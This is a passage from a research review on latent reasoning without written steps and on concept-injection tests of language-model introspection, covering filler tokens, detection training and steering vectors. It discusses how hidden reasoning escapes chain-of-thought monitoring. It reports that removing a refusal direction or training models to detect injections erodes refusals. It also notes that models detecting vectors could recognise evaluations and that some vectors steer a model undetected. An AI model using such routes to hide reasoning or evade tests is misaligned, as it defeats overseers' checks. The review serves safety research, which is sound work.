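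Sachan (2023), in *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, found no benefit from filler tokens for the early language models GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that a small model could learn to use filler tokens with the right training. Their main task was to decide whether a list contains three items whose digits in each position add up to a number ending in zero. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three items qualify, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both equal 10.

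On lists of 12 three-digit items, a 34-million-parameter model scored 100% with dots before its answer. Without dots it scored 66%, which is close to chance, even after five times as many passes through the data. The model that scored 100% was trained half on examples with dots and half on examples with written working, which listed the sum of every pair of items in a fixed order. No sum depends on an earlier one, so the model can compute them all at once, each at its own dot.

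Two other kinds of training failed. Models trained only on examples with dots scored about 71% on lists of 14 items, no better than without dots. Pfau and colleagues also tried more natural written working, in which later steps depended on earlier results, but in eight of nine runs the models did not learn to use the dots. This working was also correct, but unlike the working that succeeded, it described a calculation that the models could not do with dots.

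### Large models that use filler without special training

Pfau and colleagues thought that language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research later found that several recent models do, apparently without being trained to. Greenblatt had models answer 907 fairly easy competition problems immediately. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of them, and 51% when the numbers 1 to 300 followed the problem in the prompt. Placeholder Latin text and repeating the problem five times each worked as well as the numbers.

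On generated arithmetic problems, filler raised Opus 4.5's score from 47% to 59% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 43% to 57%, but made no clear difference for GPT-4, GPT-5.1 or Qwen3 235B. The earliest model to gain measurably from filler or repetition was Claude 3 Opus, from 2024, so the ability had existed for well over a year before anyone reported it. Greenblatt could not rule out that filler helps only with arithmetic, since the problems involve a lot of it.

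Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, looked for the calculation inside two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Filler dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on small systems of equations from 31% to 61%, and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. When the models had to add two recalled numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, the first number appeared in the activations at the early dots, the second at later dots, and the sum just before the answer. When DeepSeek V3 got the sum wrong, its activations usually still contained both numbers but not the sum.

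To test whether the model uses these activations, Brauer and colleagues copied them from one question to another. The first question's answer then rose from about 96th to 11th among the model's predictions for the second question, and the model gave it as its answer 13% of the time. Filler therefore does more than change how the model interprets the prompt. But it helped Qwen3 480B only slightly on one task and not at all on addition.

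Large models have also improved at combining facts without written steps. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) tests this with questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died. (Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon.) The questions combine facts that are unlikely to appear together, and always guessing the most common answer scores below 5%.

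| Model | Two facts | Three facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4, no filler | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4, with filler | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, no filler | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 60% | 34% |

With four facts, every model was at or near chance. The Gemini figures are less certain because users can't switch off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt wrote the start of the model's answer and counted any response with visible reasoning as wrong, but the model may still have done some hidden reasoning.

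Ordinary pretraining seems to produce this ability late. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), only the models from the largest runs, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of text, beat guessing on a simple two-step question about birth years, and they barely did so. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of that advantage.

These measurements matter for safety because developers read models' written reasoning to check for bad intentions, and that check misses any reasoning a model doesn't write down. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* extends the measurements to 43 benchmarks and 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, and recommends that AI companies track how long a task their models can do without written reasoning. Brauer and colleagues recovered the hidden intermediate values from the activations in 82–94% of cases,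 which is some reassurance. But their tasks had simple, known steps, and a developer would need access to the model's internals to use this method.

### The form of supervision

For multiplication and the three-item sums, the same architecture failed with one kind of training and succeeded with another, depending on what the training taught it about intermediate results. When training covers only final answers, a model that computes one of the ten products needed for a middle digit probably predicts that digit hardly any better than before, so training does little to reinforce this partial progress. Removing the written steps gradually avoids this problem because the model learns the steps while they are still visible.

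Training a model on the correct intermediate result, or bridge, helps little if the bridge is in the wrong form. Balesni's extra losses trained the model toward the correct bridge as an output word or an input word, and they barely helped. Shi's loss specified the same bridge in the form the second step uses, and accuracy nearly tripled.

An evaluator can therefore underestimate a model by choosing the wrong form of supervision, as well as by choosing poor training examples. Someone who had trained GPT-2 Small on nine-digit products and seen it score 0% would have concluded that it couldn't do the task. To get a better result, they would have needed to know the intermediate steps, which are easy to write down for multiplication but unknown for many abilities.

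## Noticing an injected concept: how the ability appears without being trained for

Researchers can teach a model multiplication by showing it the right answer and every step towards it. Reports on a model's own internal state are harder to teach, and harder to mark, because normally nobody knows the right answer. A model that says it is thinking about the sea may be describing its activations, or it may be imitating what people write about themselves. Concept injection solves the marking problem because the researcher adds a known concept to the activations and therefore knows what an accurate report would contain.

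### Adding a known concept to the activations

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey computed concept vectors in much the same way as Fonseca Rivera, from requests such as "Tell me about bread". To inject bread into a different conversation, Lindsey added its vector $v_{\text{bread}}$ to the activations $h$ at the layer it came from, starting just before the question and continuing until the end of the model's answer:

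$$h' = h + \alpha\, v_{\text{bread}}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the injection. The model usually notices nothing if $\alpha$ is too low, and rambles about bread or produces garbled text if it is too high. Lindsey tried strengths from 1 to 8 at many layers. In Claude Opus 4.1, strengths of 2 and 4 worked best, at a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.

The text is identical with and without the injection, so the model can't detect the injection from the prompt. Some other tests of self-report lack this safeguard. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined a test in which models predicted labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activations. A simple classifier given only the input words, before any processing by the model, predicted the labels at least as well as the models did.

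### What the Claude models reported

Lindsey's prompt told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so on half of the trials. It then asked whether the model detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the answers. A successful answer had to be coherent, claim a detection and name the right concept. The model also had to claim the detection before it wrote the concept's name. Without this last rule, a model could write an out-of-place word, read it back and infer that someone had injected it. Opus 4.1 did this in one trial. It denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence and then changed its answer.

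Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time, with 50 concepts and the best settings. In 100 trials without an injected concept, the released Claude models never falsely claimed to detect one. Many failures were plain denials, but in some the concept still affected the wording. For example, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting a thought and added that the ocean remained calm.

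Lindsey tested several less interesting explanations. The vectors might push the model towards "yes", so Lindsey injected them while asking 20 unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater. The model did not say yes more often, although other researchers have since found such a bias in some open models. The model might also claim to detect something only because that lets it mention the concept. When the prompt invited it to discuss any concept if it detected nothing, it still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials. Random vectors worked less well than concept vectors. The model noticed them in only 9 of 100 trials, even at a size equivalent to strength 8.

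The ability depended heavily on the prompt. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without explaining injection, 2 answers in 50 suggested that the model had noticed the concept.

In another experiment, Lindsey put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into a model's answer and then asked the model whether it had meant to say the word. Models usually called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected "bread" into the activations for the preceding text, they were more likely to say they had meant it, and sometimes invented a reason. This suggests that their answers depended on their earlier activations as well as on the text. The effect was strongest when the injection was made at an earlier layer than the one that worked best for detecting injected thoughts, so the two abilities probably use different mechanisms.

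### Four criteria for an introspective report

Lindsey counts a report as introspective if it meets four criteria. The first is accuracy, meaning that the report correctly describes the model's internal state. The second is grounding, meaning that the report would change if that state changed. The third is internality, which rules out reports that the model infers from reading its own output. The fourth is metacognitive representation, meaning that the model registers internally that it has a thought before reporting it. A report would fail this last criterion if an injection only made the model more likely to say "love", and the model wrote "I am thinking about" as a stock phrase and then finished the sentence with "love".

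Successful injection trials are good evidence for the first three criteria but indirect evidence for the fourth. An urge to say "bread" isn't enough for the model to answer whether anything unusual is present, so it seems to need a further step. Lindsey does not claim to have found that step and advises against drawing strong conclusions about consciousness from the results.

It is also unclear whether the ability is emergent, that is, whether it appears only above a certain model size. The two most capable models did best, but among the other Claude models success did not closely follow capability. Some older models were reluctant to take part, and versions trained not to refuse did better. Lindsey therefore suspected that some of the differences came from quirks of post-training, the stages after pretraining that turn a model into an assistant. Lindsey suggested that light training might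 help by removing those differences, but did not predict that it would create the ability in models that lack it.

### Which stage of training produces it

None of the base models that Lindsey tested could tell injected trials from ordinary ones. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Uzay Macar and colleagues used open models to look for the stage of training at which the ability appears. The base version of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 reported detecting a thought in about 40% of injected trials and 42% of trials without an injection. The post-trained version reported a detection in 38% of injected trials and none of the others. Post-training eliminated the false reports without increasing the rate of reports on injected trials.

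The developers of OLMo-3.1-32B have published a copy of the model from each stage of training. The base and supervised fine-tuning versions could not tell the two kinds of trial apart, and the version after preference optimization (DPO) was the first that could. To find out which part of DPO was responsible, Macar and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on 5,000 of the developers' preference pairs. The score is the detection rate minus the false-positive rate, in percentage points:

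| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Official supervised fine-tuning | −11.5 |
| Then more fine-tuning on the preferred answers only | −13.5 |
| Then DPO on the pairs | +14.4 |
| Then DPO with half the pairs swapped at random | +0.6 |
| Then DPO with every pair swapped | −21.8 |
| DPO on the base model, without supervised fine-tuning | +8.4 |

Training the model to prefer better answers over worse ones helped, but training it to imitate the preferred answers did not. A different training objective that also contrasted good and bad answers gave +14.3. The pairs were not specifically related to introspection. Pairs about mathematics alone gave +7.8 and multilingual pairs alone +14.9, and removing any one subject did not eliminate the effect. The ability was therefore a by-product of training for other purposes. Macar and colleagues did not find out why learning from contrasts has this effect.

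The effect was modest. The best OLMo adapters both detected and named the concept in only about 7% of injected trials. DPO explains less of the result for Gemma. Starting from Gemma's base model, the researchers reached at most +4.6, compared with +38.2 for the finished model, so Google's post-training must have included something else that mattered.

Success also varied widely between concepts. Of 500 concepts, Gemma detected 55 at least 90% of the time and never detected 63. It always detected garlic and never detected silk. Gemma tended to do best with concrete, vivid concepts, while Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". The absence of false positives also depended on the wording of the prompt. The researchers numbered their trials from 1 to 10. When they labelled a trial "Trial 30" instead, Gemma reliably claimed to detect apples even though they had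 injected nothing.

### A default "no" and the signals that suppress it

Macar and colleagues used transcoders to study how Gemma detects an injection. A transcoder is a separately trained stand-in for part of a model that breaks that part's computation into features, each of which responds to a particular kind of content. They found two groups of features that mattered for detection.

Features in one group, called gates, push the model towards answering "no" and are most active when there is no injection. Features in the other group, called evidence carriers, become more active as an injection gets stronger, and they suppress the gates. There are hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers, each sensitive to certain kinds of disturbance. For example, one that responded to "granite" normally responds to geological terms. When enough carriers are active, the gates weaken and the model can answer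 "yes".

The researchers tested this account by changing the features directly. When they reset the 200 strongest gates to the values they have without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' values from injected trials into trials without an injection, the model claimed to detect an injected concept up to 25% of the time. Switching off the carriers roughly doubled the activity of the most important gate. No small set of carriers made much difference, so the signal seems to be spread across many of them.

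They also tested whether successful vectors just push the model towards "yes". If so, reversing a vector should push the model towards "no". They took pairs of easily detected concepts and injected the difference between the two vectors in each direction. In 23% of the pairs, the model detected the injection in both directions. A single push towards "yes" can't explain that, although it may contribute to the overall detection rate.

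The most important gate responded much more weakly to injections in the base model. Macar and colleagues conclude that post-training develops this part of the mechanism rather than just bringing out something that already existed. If so, the assistant acquired part of the ability during post-training even though nobody was trying to teach it.

A transcoder only approximates the model, so its features may not match the model's real computation exactly. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, avoided this problem by studying the attention heads of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. The models had to say which of ten positions in a text the researchers had disturbed, if any, and none had special training for this task. In each model, a group of 32 heads in the middle layers influenced whether it reported a disturbance,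 and one or two later heads helped select the position. Resetting the first group suppressed reports even when the later heads still carried information about the position. Macar and colleagues found no single head that mattered, but they tested heads one at a time and used a different task.

### Weakening the habit of denial

If a default "no" prevents some correct reports, weakening it should produce more of them. Post-training often teaches models to deny having thoughts or internal states, and Macar and colleagues suspected that this behavior was linked to refusing harmful requests. They calculated a "refusal direction" from the difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless instructions, then removed that direction from Gemma's activations. At an injection strength of 2, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false positives rose from zero to 7.3%. The share of trials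 in which Gemma also named the concept rose from 4.6% to 24.1%.

Removing the refusal direction also improved detection in four other models, though by varying amounts, and removing a random direction generally did not. However, removing the refusal direction makes a model more willing to comply with harmful requests.

The researchers then tried to train the models to deny internal states less. They applied DPO to about 1,000 pairs in which the preferred answer affirmed having internal states, or something that plays a similar role, and the rejected answer denied it. In most of the five models they tested, detection rose while false positives stayed near zero. Pairs that rewarded emotional language also raised detection, but false positives rose sharply too. Pairs that rewarded cautious wording had no effect. Supervised fine-tuning on the same answers often led models to claim detections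 indiscriminately.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found independent evidence of suppression in two much larger models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. In trials where the model denied that a concept had been injected, they read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" at intermediate layers. In the middle layers, the ratio of "yes" to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, but fell again before the model answered.

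Macar and colleagues also trained Gemma on the task itself, giving it the correct answers for 400 concepts with and without an injection. They trained only one bias vector, a list of 5,376 numbers that the model adds to the output of one layer for every input. On 100 held-out concepts, detection rose by 75 percentage points and correct naming by 55, with no false positives.

This result is strong evidence that training elicited an existing ability. The trained vector is the same whether or not there is an injection, so it carries no information about which trials contain one. The rest of the model must already have been computing that difference, and the vector made the model more likely to report it. Injections also worked best at much the same layers as before training, as we would expect if training had amplified an existing mechanism.

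### Detecting a disturbance without knowing what it is

Lindsey counts a trial as a success only if the model both notices an injection and names the concept. Lederman and Mahowald argue that these are different abilities and that models have only the first. They injected 821 concepts into their two models. At the best layer for detection, Qwen claimed to detect a thought in 54% of coherent answers. It did not name the right concept in more than 14% at any layer.

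About three quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21%. When asked to name a word with no injection, Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97%. The other wrong guesses tended to be concrete, pleasant things and showed no clear relation to the injected concept. If the model could partly detect the concept, we would expect more of the wrong guesses to be related to it.

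Lederman and Mahowald's explanation is that a model senses that something is unusual and then guesses what it is. It sometimes guesses correctly because an injection makes any model more likely to talk about the concept. They tested this in three further experiments:

- When they stopped the injection at the end of the question, Qwen detected it almost as often, but for injections at later layers it mentioned the concept much less.
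- When they replaced the model's earlier "Ok" with the concept's name, correct naming rose by up to 18 points in Qwen and detection by up to 11.
- Qwen's wrong guesses came about 12 words into its answer. Correct ones came later, after about 15 to 43 words depending on the layer.

These results cast doubt on whether correctly naming an injected concept is evidence of introspection, even when the model really does detect the injection. Macar and colleagues' findings partly support this, since detection worked best when the concept was injected in the middle layers, while naming worked best with injections in later layers. Lederman and Mahowald compare the pattern to a psychological theory that people notice something has happened in their minds and then make up an explanation.

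Their controls raise doubts about detection too. They asked Qwen whether a researcher had injected a thought into a different model, about which it had no information. At many layers, injecting a concept into Qwen made it say yes to this about as often as to the question about itself. At one setting where the two questions gave clearly different results, Qwen still said in 29% of answers that it could feel hands, and in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. It claimed to detect its own injection more often than either, so a general readiness to accept strange claims explains only some of the effect. Researchers can avoid the yes-or-no question by asking the model which of several sentences they disturbed, a test that *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) attributes to Hahami and colleagues.

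In an earlier version of their paper, Lederman and Mahowald treated the gap between the two questions as evidence that models have direct access to their own states. They later noticed that the question about another model came in a much longer prompt. When they put the question about Qwen itself into a similarly long prompt, detection in the early layers fell to about the same level. A gap remained at many settings when they shortened the prompt about another model, but they are now less confident in their original conclusion.

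### Injections and unusual prompts

Singh and colleagues accept that models detect something, but question whether it is the injection. In Lindsey's experiment, the trials with altered activations were also the only unusual ones, so a model that could detect only that something was odd would do just as well. Singh and colleagues therefore added trials without an injection in which a long prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept and must bring it into every answer.

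When the only choices were "injected" and "not injected", Gemma 3 27B reported an injection in 11% of injected trials and 49% of the trials with the obsessive prompt. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B also often mistook the prompt for an injection. The researchers then added a third choice, that someone had manipulated the prompt. With one version of the instructions, Llama-3.1-70B answered as follows:

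| What the researchers did | Answered "nothing" | Answered "injected thought" | Answered "manipulated prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| Injected a concept | 22% | 40% | 38% |
| Added the obsessive prompt | 55% | 17% | 28% |

The model detected injections more often than it detected the obsessive prompt, but it was poor at telling the two apart. When it reported some kind of interference, it chose "injected thought" 52% of the time after an injection and 38% of the time after the prompt. Singh and colleagues conclude that a general sensitivity to irregularity would explain the results.

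Two features of the experiment may have made the confusion worse. A model told to mention a concept in every answer can comply by claiming that someone injected it, whether or not the model detects anything odd. The researchers also used the injection settings that gave the most correct answers, which for this model meant injecting at layer 2 of 80. An injection that early may act much like a change to the input words. Lindsey and Macar's group injected past the middle of the model, where a disturbance may be easier to distinguish from text.

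Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly can be a form of introspection. By Lindsey's criteria, a model's report of an internal change is introspective if it depends on that change through an internal route and isn't a direct translation of the change into words. In their models, the attention heads that controlled whether the model reported a change were separate from those that selected the change's position, which suggests that the report involves more than direct translation.

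Singh and colleagues have a stricter idea of introspection. A simple program could accurately print "my activations were altered" whenever a number exceeded a threshold, but few people would say that it monitors its own states. Singh and colleagues would be more convinced by an internal signal that responded to many kinds of abnormal processing and that the model also used for other purposes, such as expressing less confidence. The signal should also not respond to unusually large activations when nothing had been injected. They excluded models fine-tuned to detect injections, because fine-tuning might install a mechanism that works only for that task.

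Without training for it, a model may not be able to notice every kind of injected state. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes injecting a pain state into a model. The injection changed the model's behaviour, and researchers could still read the state from its activations where the answer formed. In all but one test, the model reported the state no more often than in matched control trials, and in that test it did so 2.2 percentage points more often. After training, it could name the state without error.

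## Noticing an injected concept: training the ability directly

In November 2025, Fonseca Rivera tested Lindsey's guess that explicit training would make models better at noticing injected concepts. Before training, DeepSeek-7B reported an injection in 1.2% of injected trials and named the right concept in 0.4%. It reported an injection more often, in 6.7% of trials, when there was none, so its few correct reports were not evidence that it could detect injections.

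The task was harder than Lindsey's in one respect. Lindsey kept adding the concept vector while the model wrote its answer, but Fonseca Rivera added it only at the prompt's last token, at layer 20 of 30, so it couldn't keep pushing the model towards the concept's name. After the first word of its answer, the model could use the injection only by attending back to that token.

After fine-tuning on 40 concepts, the model detected 95% of injections with the 20 held-out concepts. It named 85% of them correctly at the weakest strength but only 55% at the strongest, perhaps because strong injections also disrupt the model's writing, as they did in Claude. It made no false claims in 60 trials without an injection. The samples are small, so each held-out concept counts for five percentage points, and zero false positives in 60 trials is consistent with a true rate of up to about 5%. Forty of those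 trials used training concepts, and the results from the other 20 alone are consistent with a rate of up to 14%.

Fonseca Rivera also got better results from the untrained model by putting examples in the prompt or giving it a different persona. He concluded that the model already had the ability but had learned to deny it during post-training. The signs of suppression in larger models make this plausible. But a larger experiment showed that DeepSeek-7B's success was less general than it first seemed.

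### Seven models and 121 new concepts

For that experiment, described in *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and David Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven models on 500 concepts and tested them on 121 others. The test concepts were much more varied than the first 20 and included abstract nouns, verbs, words in many languages and kinds of text such as SQL queries.

The training data was more demanding too. In half of the examples, the model had to name an injected concept. In a quarter, the prompt suggested a different concept from the injected one. In an eighth, the researchers injected a random vector of the same length as a concept vector, and in the last eighth they injected nothing. In both of these cases, the model had to deny that a concept had been injected. The researchers also mixed in an equal amount of ordinary instruction-following data to protect the models' other abilities.

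| Model | Detected before training | Detected after | Named correctly after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| QwQ 32B | 5.8% | 94.8% | 70.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

In the main test, none of the seven trained models claimed to detect an injection when there was none. For five of them, this is strong evidence that training can induce the ability to detect concept vectors of this kind.

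DeepSeek-7B detected only half of the injections, compared with 95% in the first experiment. The drop may be partly because the new test used more varied concepts and averaged over four injection strengths, including weak ones that are hard to detect. Llama 3 8B's low score also seems to depend on the test conditions, because the model detected 88% of injections at almost the same depth in a separate comparison of layers.

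Rivera and Africa had expected detection to rise sharply with strength. Suppose that activations vary around their usual values in a bell-shaped distribution with covariance $\Sigma$. How well the best possible detector can spot a known vector $v$ at strength $\alpha$ then depends on

$$\text{SNR} = \alpha\sqrt{v^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}v}$$

A detector with a cutoff that allows 1% false alarms catches about 9% of injections that shift its reading by one standard deviation, 75% at three and over 99% at five, where the standard deviation is that of its reading without an injection. Gemma 2 9B's detection rate rose in much the same way, from zero at strength 0.5 to 56% at strength 1 and 94% at strength 2.

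The best detector in this model is also simple, since it only compares a weighted sum of the activations with a cutoff. Language models compute weighted sums of their activations at every layer, so fine-tuning should be able to build such a detector without much difficulty.

### Directions outside the training data

A detector made from a weighted sum responds only to the directions it was built for. To test how narrow the trained models' detection was, Rivera and Africa computed concept vectors for Gemma 2 9B in several other ways and rescaled them all to the same length. They compared each with the vector from the training method using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

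| How the vector was computed | Cosine with training method | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages (training method) | 1.00 | 89% |
| Difference of geometric medians | 0.94 | 96% |
| Logistic regression | 0.86 | 91% |
| Support vector machine | 0.80 | 89% |
| Ridge regression | 0.70 | 64% |
| Principal component analysis | 0.29 | 1% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.24 | 9% |
| Random direction | 0.00 | 0% |

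They conclude that the model learned to detect a family of directions rather than anomalies in general. This was likely, since they trained the model to deny that random vectors were injections. Some of the undetected vectors may also represent the concept poorly. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which a concept's activations vary most, which may reflect the wording of the prompts more than the concept. Still, someone who wanted to steer the model unnoticed could use one of the methods that produced undetected vectors.

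Rivera and Africa also traced how the disturbance develops inside Gemma 2 9B. Disturbances from different concepts start in different directions, then turn towards a shared direction over the following 13 layers, with their average cosine similarity to it rising from about 0.2 to about 0.75. Some convergence is expected, because the last layer's activations determine the next word and the detection reports that the model was trained to give begin in similar ways.

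A more informative test used a fixed linear formula, fitted to 140 concepts, to predict what an injected vector becomes by the last layer. When the researchers inserted the predicted vector into the last layer, the probability of detection was 0.503, almost the same as after a normal injection (0.502). Inserting the original vector there gave only 0.326. So the trained model depends on how the intermediate layers change the vector.

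A similar formula described the model before fine-tuning almost as well, but the disturbance it predicted did not make the trained model report a detection. Rivera and Africa infer that training redirected an existing process instead of building a new one. This is weak evidence that the untrained model already had the ability, because any network passes disturbances from one layer to the next.

The final disturbance makes "Yes" much more probable and "No" much less probable. The researchers didn't run a control with unrelated yes-or-no questions during an injection, so it is unclear whether the trained models would also say yes to those.

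### What detection training costs

Training Gemma 2 9B to notice injected concepts lowered its MMLU score from 73.9% to 51.1% and its GSM8K score from 82.8% to 13.0%. The Qwen models' scores fell less. GSM8K requires written reasoning, and much of the training data contained short answers, so some of the drop on GSM8K may come from the model learning to answer briefly.

Developers can weaken a LoRA adapter after training by multiplying its added weights by a number below 1. For Gemma, this gave a range of compromises:

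| Adapter strength | GSM8K | MMLU | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no adapter) | 82.8% | 73.9% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 78.1% | 70.9% | 43% |
| 0.7 | 66.5% | 67.0% | 77% |
| 0.9 | 33.2% | 58.0% | 100% |
| 1.0 (full adapter) | 13.0% | 51.1% | 95% |

Scaling the adapter down to 0.9 did not reduce detection and recovered 20 points on GSM8K. But no setting kept both abilities. At 0.7, the model missed nearly a quarter of the injections and was still 16 points worse at mathematics than before training.

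Rivera and Africa found that five models became more susceptible to injected vectors after being trained to detect them. They tested the models on 150 factual questions, using vectors that pushed them towards a particular wrong answer. The share of answers that matched the intended wrong one rose in all five models, including from 14% to 40% in Gemma 2 9B and from 24% to 29% in Qwen 2.5 7B.

This doesn't necessarily mean that the trained models were easier to mislead. Strong injections often made the untrained models write nonsense, which counted as a failure to steer them. At the highest strength, 55% of the answers from the untrained Qwen 2.5 32B were incoherent. The trained models stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. But there is no sign that detecting the vector helped any of them ignore it.

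Detection training also weakened the effects of safety training. Without any injection, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 1% of harmful requests before detection training and 23% after. Injecting a vector that encourages compliance, at its greatest strength, raised compliance to 19% before the training and 55% after. The loss of refusals may be connected to the new ability, since *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that suppressing refusal improves detection. Rivera and Africa offer a simpler explanation, that even light fine-tuning on harmless data can erode refusals.

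These results matter for safety tests that rely on injected vectors. Researchers have used such vectors, for example, to suppress a model's awareness that it is being evaluated. If the model can detect the vector, it may recognise the test anyway. Each training run in this study took only about four hours on a single GPU.

### Finding the disturbed sentence

Hahami, Sinha and Jain avoid yes-or-no questions in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*. Injections made Llama-3.1-8B more likely to answer "yes" whatever the question was, so a small model's "yes" is no evidence that it has noticed anything.

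They instead show the model a numbered list of sentences, inject a vector while it processes one of them, and ask which sentence they disturbed. A general push towards answering "yes" doesn't help the model here, and neither does a preference for a particular number, because they inject into each sentence in turn. With five sentences and the best choice of layer and strength, an untrained Llama model with 3 billion parameters was right about 65% of the time, and one with 8 billion about 88%. The 1-billion-parameter model was at or below the 20% expected from guessing.

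They then trained LoRA adapters on lists of ten sentences. If the injection was in sentence $i$, the loss was

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(i \mid \text{prompt})$$

Each of the three training rounds used 100 concepts, with ten trials per concept, and the injection layer varied at random. The tests used 50 held-out concepts. They also included a task the models had not practised, in which the researchers injected the same concept into two sentences at different strengths and asked which injection was stronger.

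| Model | Location, average before | Location, average after | Location, best setting before | Location, best setting after | Strength, average before | Strength, average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 9.6% | 60.6% | 15.4% | 100% | 30.2% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3B | 14.4% | 34.7% | 100% | 100% | 41.6% | 42.5% |
| Llama 8B | 16.8% | 28.3% | 100% | 100% | 44.1% | 48.1% |
| Guessing | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 50% | 50% |

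The averages cover all tested layers and strengths. They cannot reach 100%, because an injection near the end of the network leaves few or no later layers to carry it to the point where the model answers.

The 1-billion-parameter model changed the most. Before training, it was close to guessing at every combination of layer and strength. Afterwards, it was right 61% of the time on average and always right at its best setting. The two larger models could already do the task perfectly at their best settings, so training mainly widened the range of settings at which they succeeded.

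The evidence for transfer to the second task, comparing injection strengths, is much weaker. Hahami and colleagues highlight a version of the training in which the 1-billion-parameter model also learned to name the concept. This training raised the model's average score on the comparison task from 30.2% to 52.2%, but guessing would give 50%. Always choosing the first sentence would also give 50%, because each pair appeared in both orders. At 30.2%, the untrained model tended to choose the weaker injection, and training mostly removed that tendency. The trained model reached 100% at its best setting, which suggests that something carried over, but the average gives little support to the claim that it learned a general way of reading its own activations.

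Training worked much better when the researchers varied the injection layer and used concept vectors. The 1-billion model's average on locating the sentence rose only to 28.2% when they always injected at layer 3, and only to 14.9% when they varied the layer but trained on random vectors. Concept vectors may be easier to learn from because they are less varied. For about half of the concepts, all nouns, the researchers computed the vectors by subtracting the same average from the activations for similar prompts, so at least those vectors may share features that a model can learn to recognise.

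The models' losses on other benchmarks were small compared with Gemma's. The version of the training that gave the best location scores lowered MMLU by about 2 points in both the 1-billion and the 8-billion model, and scores on a test of common-sense reasoning hardly changed. The training used far fewer examples than Rivera and Africa's and required only a number as the answer, which may explain the difference. Hahami and colleagues did not test mathematics, where Gemma had lost the most.

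### A trace without a report

A model can fail to locate an injection even though its activations contain the answer. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues tested this in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, using checkpoints from throughout the pretraining of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model. At each checkpoint, they injected a vector into the activations for one of nine listed sentences and asked the model which sentence they had changed. The vector was four times as long as a typical activation vector. They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the sentence from the model's activations just before it answered.

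| Stage of pretraining | Linear probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Finished base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |
| Guessing | 11.1% | 11.1% |

The information was present almost from the start, but the model learned to report it much later. Some of it was present even before pretraining, since the probe was right 37.2% of the time at the first checkpoint, when the weights were still random. In a separate experiment with three random networks, a probe could still identify the sentence 21.5% of the time after 256 further tokens of text when the vector was eight times the usual length. A vector of the usual length left almost no usable trace.

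Later tokens carry a trace of the disturbed sentence because attention copies information forward from every earlier token, even with random weights. When Rubin and colleagues blocked attention to that sentence, the trace disappeared completely. Since a random network can carry the trace, its presence is not evidence of self-knowledge, and a model that reports the location of the disturbance may only have learned to read an easily readable signal.

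The finished model's 89.6% also comes from the easiest setting, with the injection at the first layer. An injection there is similar to changing the input words. At layer 6, the model was right only 37.7% of the time, while the probe was still right 83.1% of the time.

Other experiments have found the same gap between activations and reports. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), Ferrara asked Qwen2.5-7B whether anything had changed, and it gave the same answer in every scorable trial. Yet the model was less confident in that answer when there had been an intervention. Its confidence separated the two kinds of trial with a score of 0.647, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Ferrara concludes that the information exists but does not reach the verbal report. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that signals of detection inside a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model weakened in its final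 layers.

### Which abilities come from pretraining

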